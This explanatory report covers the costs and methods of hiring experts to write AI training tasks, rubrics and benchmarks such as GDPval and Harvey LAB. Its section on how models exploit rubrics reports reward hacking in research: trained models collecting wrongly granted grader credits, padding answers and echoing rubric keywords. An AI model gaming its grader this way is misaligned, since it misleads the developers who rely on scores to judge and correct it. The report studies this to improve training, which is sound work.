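### Hourly rates

The median advertised rate for all AI training work was $50 an hour in early December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which drew on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. The median for coding work was $60, according to the same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). A few professionals can get far more. Recruiters were offering attorneys up to $400 an hour in October, specialists in condensed matter physics $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*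 (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

Pay depends at least as much on the vendor as on the profession. The table shows median advertised rates at the best- and worst-paying vendor in each field as of 4 December 2026, from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
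| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of the difference is because vendors hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, Surge's median for law, medicine and finance combined was $300, against $24 at Volga Partners. The two are probably buying different work, since a lawyer who checks whether a chatbot's answer reads well and one who drafts a merger task both count as legal experts. The site also earns referral fees, and its medians are based on advertisements rather than hours worked.

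Mercor puts its average contracted rate at $90 an hour. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 in January 2026 and found Mercor advertising rates from $10 for bilingual work to $150 for finance. Between January and November, Mercor's daily payments to experts doubled from about $2 million to more than $4 million, while the average rate rose by less than 5%. Unless the mix of work changed a lot, Mercor bought about twice as much expert labour at nearly the same hourly rate, which is a good sign for developers who worry that experts will become unaffordable.

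A high hourly rate doesn't mean a high income. Dividing $4 million a day among the 30,000 contractors that The Star mentions gives an average of about $133 each, or about an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour.

Workers also say that much of their time is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier (owned by Scale AI) and its competitors. John, who was about to start a PhD in literature, took a job at $15 an hour. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. Another Outlier worker, in Portugal, estimated earning about $4 an hour after counting all unpaid time, and one in the United States estimated less than $5. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, which found that 34% of their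 hours were unpaid. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also lists waiting for work and unpaid training among the problems of US data workers.

Most of this evidence concerns generalist work. A banker who lost a third of her time in the same way would earn $60 an hour instead of $90, but it is hard to tell whether experts lose that much. Experts can also face pay cuts. One Mercor contractor moved to a new project that paid $5 less an hour for nearly identical tasks, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor called the contractors' claims inaccurate.

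### The vendor's share

The research firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's customers pay, which leaves 30–40% for Mercor's costs and profit. The financial document that Weinberg and Hornstein describe puts the contractors' share at about two thirds. These estimates may not be independent, because Sacra's figure for Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 is the same as the document's.

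Mercor's daily payments provide a rough check on the earlier estimate. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion in June ($5.5 million a day) and, by Sacra's estimate, $3 billion at the end of October ($8.2 million a day). Payments of $4 million a day in August would be between 49% and 73% of revenue. That range makes the earlier estimate plausible but is too wide to narrow it. Surge or Handshake AI may also keep quite different shares from Mercor.

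In return, the vendor staffs a project faster than the developer could hire. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, quote a founder on what the big vendors offer: "they have the guys". Developers have still been bringing more of the work in-house, partly to avoid the vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

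### What each payment scheme rewards

Experts paid by the hour can take the time to be thorough, but they can also work slowly without losing pay, so vendors monitor their time. Outlier uses an on-screen timer, which people have to pause even to go to the toilet. Such software can show that a banker is at her desk, but not whether she is doing the work herself or pasting in a chatbot's answer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure contractors weren't "just using LLMs".

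Paying per accepted task solves the problem of slow work but creates others. Allon reports in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* that one freelancer got $300 for a Mercor trial task after a reviewer approved it. If the task took the four to six hours that Mercor considers typical, the freelancer earned $50 to $75 an hour, but a rejection would have meant no pay. This arrangement rewards speed and caution. For example, a banker paid this way would have reason to choose a packaging company with simple accounts, which a reviewer can follow easily, over one with complicated leases that would test a model better.

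Outlier combined the two schemes on some projects. It paid by the hour up to a time limit, then at a lower rate, and then nothing if the task was still unfinished. A US teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher found only one before time ran out and risked getting no pay for the task. Some contractors have sued over practices like this.

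A vendor can also pay a bonus for questions that defeat a current model. This costs little to run because the model does the checking. However, the bonus can reward bad questions, since a model also appears to fail when the expert's own answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. It may also reward tasks that are too hard to be useful for training, because reinforcement learning has no better attempt to favour if every attempt fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A better bonus would pay for tasks that the model solves rarely, or require a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer.

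Prizes go only to the best entries, so the organiser gets many questions for a fixed sum. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, used prizes. They suit a physicist who already has a good question in mind or would like the credit. A banker is less likely to spend six hours on a valuation for a small chance of winning.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by buying finished work, as the Remote Labor Index did with freelancers' projects. They also buy replicas of websites for models to practise on. These often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights to environments and tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. The supplier bears the cost of any delay,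 so it has a reason to cut corners. A researcher at one lab complained about the number of buggy, hastily generated replicas on the market.

### How GPQA paid for hard questions

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but clever people outside the field could not, even with a search engine. The people who wrote and checked the questions had PhDs or were working towards them.

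One specialist wrote each question, and a second in the same field answered it and commented on it. The writer then revised the question, and a third specialist answered the new version. Finally, three people with similar training in other fields tried to answer it, with unrestricted access to the web.

The writer's bonus grew with each specialist who got the answer right and each outsider who got it wrong. The people checking the questions also earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave the outsiders a reason to try hard. An easy question would reduce the writer's bonus because outsiders would solve it, and a nonsensical one would reduce it because specialists would get it wrong too. A writer whose own answer was wrong could earn the full bonus only if both specialists made the same mistake.

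Outsiders answered only 34% of the questions correctly, although they spent more than half an hour on each on average. Guessing would have given 25%. The questions were clearly hard, but it is less clear that they were all sound, because specialists answered only 65% correctly, or 74% after the researchers discounted mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards. The specialist and the question's writer still disagreed in about a quarter of cases, perhaps because some questions were flawed and others were too hard for anyone outside a narrow subfield.

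At $90 an hour, this kind of checking would cost $135 per question for three outsiders working half an hour each, not counting specialists' pay. Asking a model costs almost nothing. GPQA's method therefore makes more sense for a few hundred questions that many developers will use to compare models than for training tasks that a developer needs by the thousand.

### The cost of one usable task

Suppose a banker spends six hours writing the packaging company task and other experts spend two hours reviewing it, all at $90 an hour. The labour costs $720. If reviewers accept 75% of tasks and the vendor pays for the rejected ones too, each usable task costs $960. If 65% of the customer's price reaches workers, the developer pays about $1,480:

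price per usable task = (hourly rate × hours) ÷ (acceptance rate × workers' share)

This is consistent with the usual range of $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, though especially complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. On the same assumptions, $200 would pay for only about 65 minutes of writing and review combined. If the banker and reviewers were paid only for accepted tasks, the developer's price could fall to about $1,110, because the experts would bear the cost of rejection.

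A developer could assign the same work to its employees. Meta's median pay was $388,200, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*, or about $194 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. If a task takes eight hours and 75% of tasks are again accepted, each usable task costs about $2,070. This estimate leaves out overheads such as offices and payroll taxes. It also omits the value of the product work the employee would otherwise have done, which Meta presumably puts at more than her salary.

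On these numbers, the employee costs 40% more than the contractor. The next table shows how much the contractor's price changes when each assumption changes on its own.

| Assumption changed | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share: 70% or 60% | $1,370 | $1,600 |
| Tasks accepted: 90% or 50% | $1,230 | $2,220 |
| Hourly rate: $24 or $300 | $390 | $4,920 |

The hourly rate matters most by far. Contracting an expert costs less than using Meta's median employee if the expert earns less than about $126 an hour. Every vendor's median rate for software work in the rate card is below that, but rates for the best-paid legal, medical and financial work are higher. Contracting a lawyer at $300 an hour costs more than twice as much as assigning the task to Meta's median employee, but that employee probably can't write a legal task. For law or banking, the better comparison is with the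 lawyers or bankers a developer would have to hire, whose pay may be quite different.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different argument for using employees. In leaked audio from an April 2026 meeting, he said that their average intelligence was "significantly higher" than that of the people available through contractors. Even if that meant reviewers accepted every task an employee wrote, each would still cost about $1,550, slightly more than the contractor's. For employees' tasks to be cheaper at the original acceptance rate, employees and their reviewers would need to finish in less than 5.7 hours instead of eight. Meta might still reasonably pay more for better tasks.

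### Why recordings are cheap to capture and costly to use

Recording employees' ordinary work, which Zuckerberg was defending, avoids most of this cost. Employees go on doing their jobs while software records them for almost nothing. Most of the expense comes afterwards, in filtering and labelling the recordings and judging the work they show.

Meta has not published what these steps cost, so this estimate is partly a guess. Suppose only one recording in ten contains something new enough to train on, and a reviewer needs half an hour to check each one. The reviewer would probably be another employee, because Meta could hardly send recordings full of private messages to outside contractors. At $194 an hour, finding one useful recording would take five hours and cost $970. Two more hours to clean and label it would bring the total to about $1,360, close to the price of a contracted task, and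 the recording would still lack grading criteria.

Models can do much of this work more cheaply. Zuckerberg said that no human reviewer watched the recordings and that they contained no identifying information. But without human review, nobody notices what the filters miss, and the databases that Meta's staff could open in June contained private conversations. Recording is cheapest where labels already exist, as they often do for code.

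### Spending on data and on computing

A task also costs money each time a model trains on it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At $15 per million tokens, this costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. They argue that a developer who spends this much on computing would be foolish to save money on the task itself. Their company builds such tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The 500,000 tokens was also a forecast, and with the 100,000 they considered typical in August 2025, five runs would cost only $480. The $15 is the retail price of Grok 4's output, which may be well above what it costs to produce. Even so, the argument helps explain why developers buy $1,480 tasks when they could get much cheaper ones.

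Estimates of total spending differ widely because they count different kinds of computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compare the revenues of several large labelling companies with the cost of the final training runs of leading models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The computing figure leaves out earlier experiments and the construction of data centres, while the revenues include work unrelated to those models. Their two case studies assume a cost of about $100 per example. At that rate, the data for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, would have cost $14 million if people had labelled all 140,000 examples, compared with $500,000 for computing.

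Developers' total budgets suggest a much smaller share. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, according to a September 2025 report by The Information that Barber and Denain cite. That would have been about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on training models in 2025. But computing costs have since risen fast. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, though this includes serving customers as well as training. Depue's *A Stargate for Data* puts spending across all data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, without giving a source. If that is right, the whole industry pays vendors well under half as much in a year as Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in those nine months.

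Expert data therefore seems affordable for the largest developers. A thousand tasks at $1,480 each for every one of the 923 US occupations in Mercor's benchmark map would cost about $1.4 billion, which Anthropic could afford but a university or small startup could not. The expense would also recur. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and the harder replacement may well take the banker more than six hours to write. Depue expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

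## How an expert's knowledge becomes a task and a rubric

A developer pays about $1,480, by the estimate above, for a request, some files, a reference answer and a rubric. The case for contracting assumes that experts can restate what they know. That assumption is true only if these documents contain the judgement the banker used in her old job.

### From a real deal to an invented one

The banker begins by recalling a deal that taught her something. Perhaps a junior colleague overvalued a packaging manufacturer because he didn't notice that one customer bought a third of its boxes. She needs that mistake for her task, but not the manufacturer's name or accounts.

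To invent a replacement, she has to change the figures as well as the names, and the figures depend on one another. If she doubles the manufacturer's debt, the interest payments and the discount rate have to change too, or models may fail the task only because the accounts are inconsistent. Multiplying every figure by the same number would keep the accounts consistent, but it would also preserve the real company's ratios, which someone might recognise. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in ProfBench by restricting their experts to documents from the public internet.

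The banker then writes the request. Wang and colleagues asked for work that an expert might give a junior colleague and that would fill a report of several pages. One of their finance tasks is to write a memo on how Gavi, the vaccine alliance, raises money on capital markets and whether other causes could do the same. The banker also has to decide how much her request should reveal about what to check. Any competent model will look at the manufacturer's customers if she asks about them, so she can test whether it does so unprompted by asking only what the company is worth.

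Next she writes the reference answer, which is the memo her colleague should have written, and then the rubric. ProfBench's experts skipped the reference answer and wrote about 15 to 60 criteria per task, each with a justification and a level of importance. A criterion has to make sense on its own, because the grader may see only the criterion and the answer. A grader who hasn't seen the accounts can't judge "uses a suitable discount rate", but almost anyone can check "uses a discount rate between 8% and 10%". To set that range, the banker has to decide how much disagreement she would accept from a colleague, which she may never have put into numbers before.

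A second expert reviews the task, and then some models attempt it. Their attempts show how hard the task is and which criteria are useful. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor Handshake AI, compares how often a stronger and a weaker model meet each criterion. A criterion that both models always meet doesn't help distinguish them. If the weaker model meets a criterion more often, the wording probably rewards the wrong thing, and the paper's method drops the criterion when the difference exceeds ten percentage points.

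ProfBench's experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including grading three models' answers. At $90 an hour, each task costs $900 to $1,800 before anyone reviews it, so the six hours of writing assumed in the estimate above may be too low. The developer can use a task for training or testing, but not both, because a model trained on a task will do better on it than on similar work. Wang and colleagues keep half of their tasks private so that models aren't trained on them.

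### How a rubric produces a score

A grader, usually another model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned, less any penalties, divided by the maximum positive points:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ maximum positive points

The banker's rubric would be longer, but four criteria are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Criterion | Points | One model's memo |
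|---|---|---|
| Uses a discount rate between 8% and 10% | 10 | Yes |
| Compares the result with the prices of at least three similar companies | 6 | No |
| States that one customer accounts for about a third of sales | 4 | Yes |
| Assumes that demand for cardboard will double | −8 | Yes |

This memo scores (10 + 4 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.30. Without the assumption about cardboard, it would score 0.70, and a memo that contained only that assumption would score −0.40.

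*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula. It also awards points for each error the answer avoids, and divides by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The same memo then scores (10 + 4) ÷ 28 = 0.50, and a blank page scores 8 ÷ 28 = 0.29 because it earns 8 points for the errors it avoids.

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known collection of expert-written rubrics. It has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, about ten each, and 262 physicians contributed to it, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. GPT-5 scored 67.2% on it in 2025. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench don't score highly on its rubrics. Those answers may have been poor, but the rubrics may also list more than a busy doctor would put in a reply.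 Experts writing a rubric seem to describe an ideal answer, which isn't quite what they do at work.

### From a score to a reward

When a model writes several memos for the same request, a common reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each memo's score with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four memos score 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. The average is 0.45, and the advantages are about −0.65, +1.53, +0.22 and −1.09. Training makes the second and third memos more likely and the other two less likely, even though all four earned points.

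The formula gives no direction when all the memos score the same, which happens often if the grader can only pass or fail an answer. A model that succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts will fail all eight in 43% of cases, according to *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the investment company Vanguard. A rubric with many criteria can still show which of the failed attempts was least bad.

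In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of training at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them using rubrics that other models had written from reference answers. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, and up to 7% higher on GPQA's hardest questions, than a model trained with a simple mark out of ten.

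A smaller experiment is more informative about experts. The researchers trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench questions that already had rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A mark out of ten, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
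| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics improved the model far more than experts' answers did, which is good evidence that physicians can put useful knowledge into criteria. But models given a reference answer wrote equally useful rubrics, even though the test used physicians' criteria and so should have favoured the physicians' rubrics. The 1.1-point difference in favour of the models' rubrics is too small to show that they were better. An expert may therefore contribute as much by writing a good answer as by writing the rubric.

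One medical question from the main experiment asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The rubric awards as many points for recommending the lower dose as for applying the formula. A model writing the rubric without that reference answer could easily have made 780 the correct dose.

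### How well models grade

Wang and colleagues tested whether models apply criteria the way experts do. Each grading model saw an answer and one criterion, without the original request, and replied yes or no. They measured agreement with the experts' decisions on a scale where coin tosses would score at most about 50 and perfect agreement would score 100. They then subtracted points from graders that favoured some models' answers over others'. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2 and cost about $41 to run. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b matched that score for $0.70 when it reasoned for longer about physics, chemistry and style. The researchers chose those categories after seeing the results, so the comparison slightly overstates its performance.

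Before the deduction for favouritism, gpt-oss-120b's agreement with experts was 89.5 in physics but 72.2 in finance, so a model would probably misgrade the banker's memo more often than a physics report. Agreement was lowest in chemistry, at 68.9. The tasks themselves may be partly responsible, since Tkachenko and colleagues later excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks because of problems such as vague criteria.

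Many of these mistakes cancel out when a benchmark averages over thousands of decisions. For the three models whose answers the experts had graded, the automatic scores differed from the experts' by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. These mistakes matter more in training, because a model earns rewards for repeating whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

### How models exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the credits Qwen had newly gained. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

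In just over a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. The rest were split fairly evenly between cases where graders credited something not stated in the answer and cases where they accepted a related but different claim. The banker can prevent some of these errors by wording her criteria carefully. For example, she should split "identifies the largest customer and estimates the effect of losing it" into two criteria, because a careless grader may give full points for the name alone.

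Other criteria are easy to satisfy without doing the work. One criterion for ProfBench's Gavi memo requires the answer to state that vaccines are among the world's most successful and cost-effective health investments. A model could put that sentence in any memo about vaccines without understanding vaccine financing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes models padding their answers and repeating a rubric's keywords, for instance by declaring that they have ensured safety.

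Better graders can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After a model trained on medical questions with the stronger grader, the three checking models preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were longer and less accurate. A largely automatic process had produced the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics. The questions differ, which could explain the gap, but doctors may also be better at foreseeing mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing model-written penalties from their rubrics made no difference to training, and suspect that anticipating a model's worst errors takes human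 experience.

The banker's eight-point penalty may therefore be the most valuable line in her rubric, but it is badly worded, because a model can avoid it by assuming that demand will rise by 90%. The penalty would be harder to get around if it applied to any growth above 5% a year that the memo doesn't support with evidence.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes an inexpensive remedy in which training ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model can't rely on any particular one. This improved scores by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and by up to 7% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The method makes existing criteria harder to exploit but doesn't add missing ones.

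### Whether models can write the rubrics

If models could write rubrics as well as experts do, developers would need far fewer expert hours. The experiments published in 2026 give mixed results.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between rubrics written by people and by models. It tested how often models chose the answer people preferred in 1,147 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people 56.4% of the time without a rubric, 58.0% with a rubric it had written itself and 85.3% with one written by people. In one example, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded an answer that made one up and calculated correctly. Having the model write more rubrics didn't help. However, the researchers chose difficult pairs, including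 many where the worse answer looked more polished, so the gap on ordinary work is probably smaller.

Two other papers also support having people write or revise rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written rubrics lack the fine detail and clinical grounding of human ones, and in *RUBAS* (2026) a rubric revised by people was generally stricter than the models' versions. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports the opposite for some writing tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's texts scored 0.864 after it revised them using criteria from a small model, compared with 0.838 using human-curated criteria. An automatic critic gave those scores, though, and its preferences may be similar to the models'.

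Tkachenko and colleagues had a model draft several rubrics, select the best, look for gaps and remove misleading criteria. They then ranked eight models' answers using these rubrics and experts' rubrics separately. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This was the best of the automatic methods they tried, and training on the rubrics improved a small model's HealthBench score by about a fifth. They still recommend that experts always review the rubrics. This advice suits Handshake AI, which sells experts' time, but the correlation of 0.43 supports it.

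Experts could also write general instructions instead of a rubric for each task. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), experts set out once what counts as evidence, how to calculate and how to allocate points. Models then research the expected figures for each new request, write the rubric and check each other's work. In-house analysts preferred these rubrics in a blind review. If the method works outside the company that built it, a bank's former analysts might spend a few weeks writing instructions instead of months writing rubrics.

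For now, it probably makes sense for the banker to write the reference memo, have a model draft criteria from it, and then correct the draft and add penalties. This would take less of her time while still relying on her judgement.

### Simulated workplaces

A request that comes with three tidy files leaves out much of a banker's job. At work she has to find the accounts, notice that they are last year's, and remember that a colleague mentioned a big customer in an email. A simulated workplace can include some of this work. Experts invent a company and fill it with email, shared folders, calendars and working software, and the model has to do its task inside that company. A banker writing the task could put the customer's contract in someone's inbox and leave two versions of the accounts in a folder.

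Filling an invented company with messages by hand takes a long time because every message has to be consistent with all the others. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead uses models to play the employees of 23 invented organisations. These employees send requests, review each other's work and can open only the files their role allows. One of the organisations, a financial modelling firm called Juniper, started with 27 files and produced 470 more in 181 simulated days. The researchers turned some of this activity into 406 tasks with an average of 45 input files each, and 71 experts commented on the tasks and rubrics. GPT-6 Astra met every required criterion on 74.4% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50.7%.

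Training on OfficeTown's data also raised a small model's score on part of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, from 65.75% to 73.65%. But a stronger model produced the demonstrations in that data, so the improvement may have had little to do with the experts or even the realistic setting. Experts who review a simulated office can remove implausible details but are less likely to notice missing ones, such as a colleague who never answers email and has to be phoned.

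### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and called this kind of knowledge tacit. The banker may feel that a growth forecast is too high before she can say why, and the reason she then writes down may not be what made her suspicious. If much of her skill works this way, her rubric contains only the part she could have taught from a textbook, and a model trained on it will not learn the rest.

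Defenders of contracting can reply that experts often recognise good work that they can't describe. The banker can choose the better of two valuations, and comparing them may help her work out why it is better. Bansal and colleagues used this approach, asking experts to grade about 100 search queries that a model had rewritten and to explain their grades. The researchers then condensed the explanations into four criteria that another model could apply. Training with this rubric and an automatic measure of search quality improved results by up to 6% over pass-or-fail rewards. This is modest support, because the training used general-knowledge questions and the automatic measure may account for some of the improvement.

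The *RubricBench* results roughly indicate how much people leave out of their rubrics. Even with human rubrics, the best graders disagreed with people's preferences in about 15% of pairs. Some disagreements were grading mistakes, such as when a model marked an answer as failing an essential requirement but still chose it. Others may involve qualities that people noticed in an answer but hadn't thought to put in the rubric. The pairs were mostly about everyday questions and code, and the share could well be higher for a valuation.

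Developers can also use an expert's judgement without asking her to explain it. They can train on her choices between answers, or have a model read her reference memo and extract criteria she didn't think to write down. Both methods depend on the skill being visible in the finished work. If the banker's main skill is knowing when a chief executive is avoiding her question, the memo won't show it.

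A recording of her work at the bank would not show that talent either, but it could show habits she no longer notices, such as checking the accounts' footnotes before the headline figures. A contracted expert could record those habits too, by working through the invented valuation on screen while explaining what she is doing.

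## Benchmarks built by contracted experts

A developer that buys the banker's valuation task can use it to train or test a model. The files and rubric would be the same either way, but a test task has to meet three conditions that a training task doesn't.

A benchmark has to stay secret so that no model trains on it. Its grading has to stay the same, because otherwise a higher score could come from a better model or from more lenient grading. Its makers also have to be able to say what it covers. Training on a thousand valuations can improve a model even if nobody knows how typical they are, but a score on them measures how well a model does bankers' work only if they are a fair sample of that work.

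FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows why benchmarks need stable grading. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model had solved 51.7% of the problems in the first three tiers. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported 85.3% for the same model on version 2 of the test. Corrected problems, a different set-up or both could explain the jump. Comparing the old figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 89% would suggest an improvement of 37 points, but the improvement on version 2 was less than four points.

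The harm from losing secrecy is harder to measure. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard, includes new tasks that Mercor's experts wrote to extend well-known public tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% on GDPval's public tasks but 75.8% on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder, and Mercor, which sells new tasks, benefits if the old ones seem no longer useful. But difficulty alone can't easily explain the results on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of bug fixing, where Claude Fable 5 fell from 95.9% on the public tasks to 78.7% on the new ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at about 83%. Mercor wrote only 50 new tasks for that test, so each new score could be off by ten points. The results suggest but don't prove that some models have learned from public tests.

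### GDPval

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover work that matters to the American economy. The benchmark covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within them the 44 occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. Fewer than one applicant in ten was accepted.

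Contracted experts wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, based on work they had done. An average of five people reviewed each task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and kept the rest private. It has also asked contractors for their actual past work, which raises confidentiality problems.

Professionals in the same occupation graded the answers by comparing unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the others by models. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each public task three times and three professionals judged each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

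Two professionals judging the same work agreed 71% of the time. The researchers counted a matching verdict as full agreement and a tie against a win or a loss as half, so coin tosses would have produced about 50%. Single verdicts are therefore unreliable. Averaging nearly 2,000 of them removes much of the random disagreement, but not any preference that most professionals share. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so part of Claude's lead may have come from tidier slides.

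OpenAI later reported wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, it instead reported a rating from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's judges, presumably AI models as in its other tests, compare different models' work on the public tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November, with 1,866 points on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. By the usual formula for such ratings, the judges would prefer Opus's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. An earlier version of the scale used professionals' work as its reference point, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version doesn't, so a high rating no longer shows whether a model beats a person.

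### APEX and Harvey LAB

Mercor's APEX-1 benchmark has 400 tasks from the work of investment banking associates, management consultants, lawyers at large firms and primary care doctors, according to the company's *Benchmarking methodology*. The model answers each task once, and another model grades the answer using a rubric written by experts. Empirical Economics of AI's *APEX*, an entry in an unfinished catalogue, puts the number of experts at 76. APEX-Agents is closer to office work because the model has to use documents, spreadsheets and other office software to do tasks that would take a banker, lawyer or consultant several hours.

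Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, worked with Mercor on a much larger legal test called Harvey LAB. Lawyers wrote its 1,749 tasks, which span 24 practice areas and require the model to produce finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. The best Harvey LAB score on Mercor's leaderboard in November was 27.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents.

Legal work may be harder for models, but the scoring rule can also have a large effect on scores. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey LAB with 120 private tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a judge passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, and one serious fabrication reduces the score to zero. Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each. The model would earn about 95% of the points on average, but it would meet all 12 criteria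 only 54% of the time (0.95¹²) if they were independent. An all-or-nothing rule makes sense for a contract, where one bad clause can ruin the client's position. It also means that the difference in ability behind scores of 27% on one test and 82% on another may be smaller than it seems.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests models on 240 past freelance projects. Each includes the client's request, the price and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include architecture, video production and game development, and half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a client would consider the model's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

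Taking tasks from freelance projects has two advantages over paying experts to invent them: somebody had already wanted the work enough to pay for it, and the tasks have real prices. GDPval had to estimate the value of its tasks from the median wage in each occupation and the task writers' estimates of the time needed. However, freelance projects differ from other work because a client who hires a stranger for a week has to put everything the stranger needs into the brief, and companies rarely give strangers their most sensitive work.

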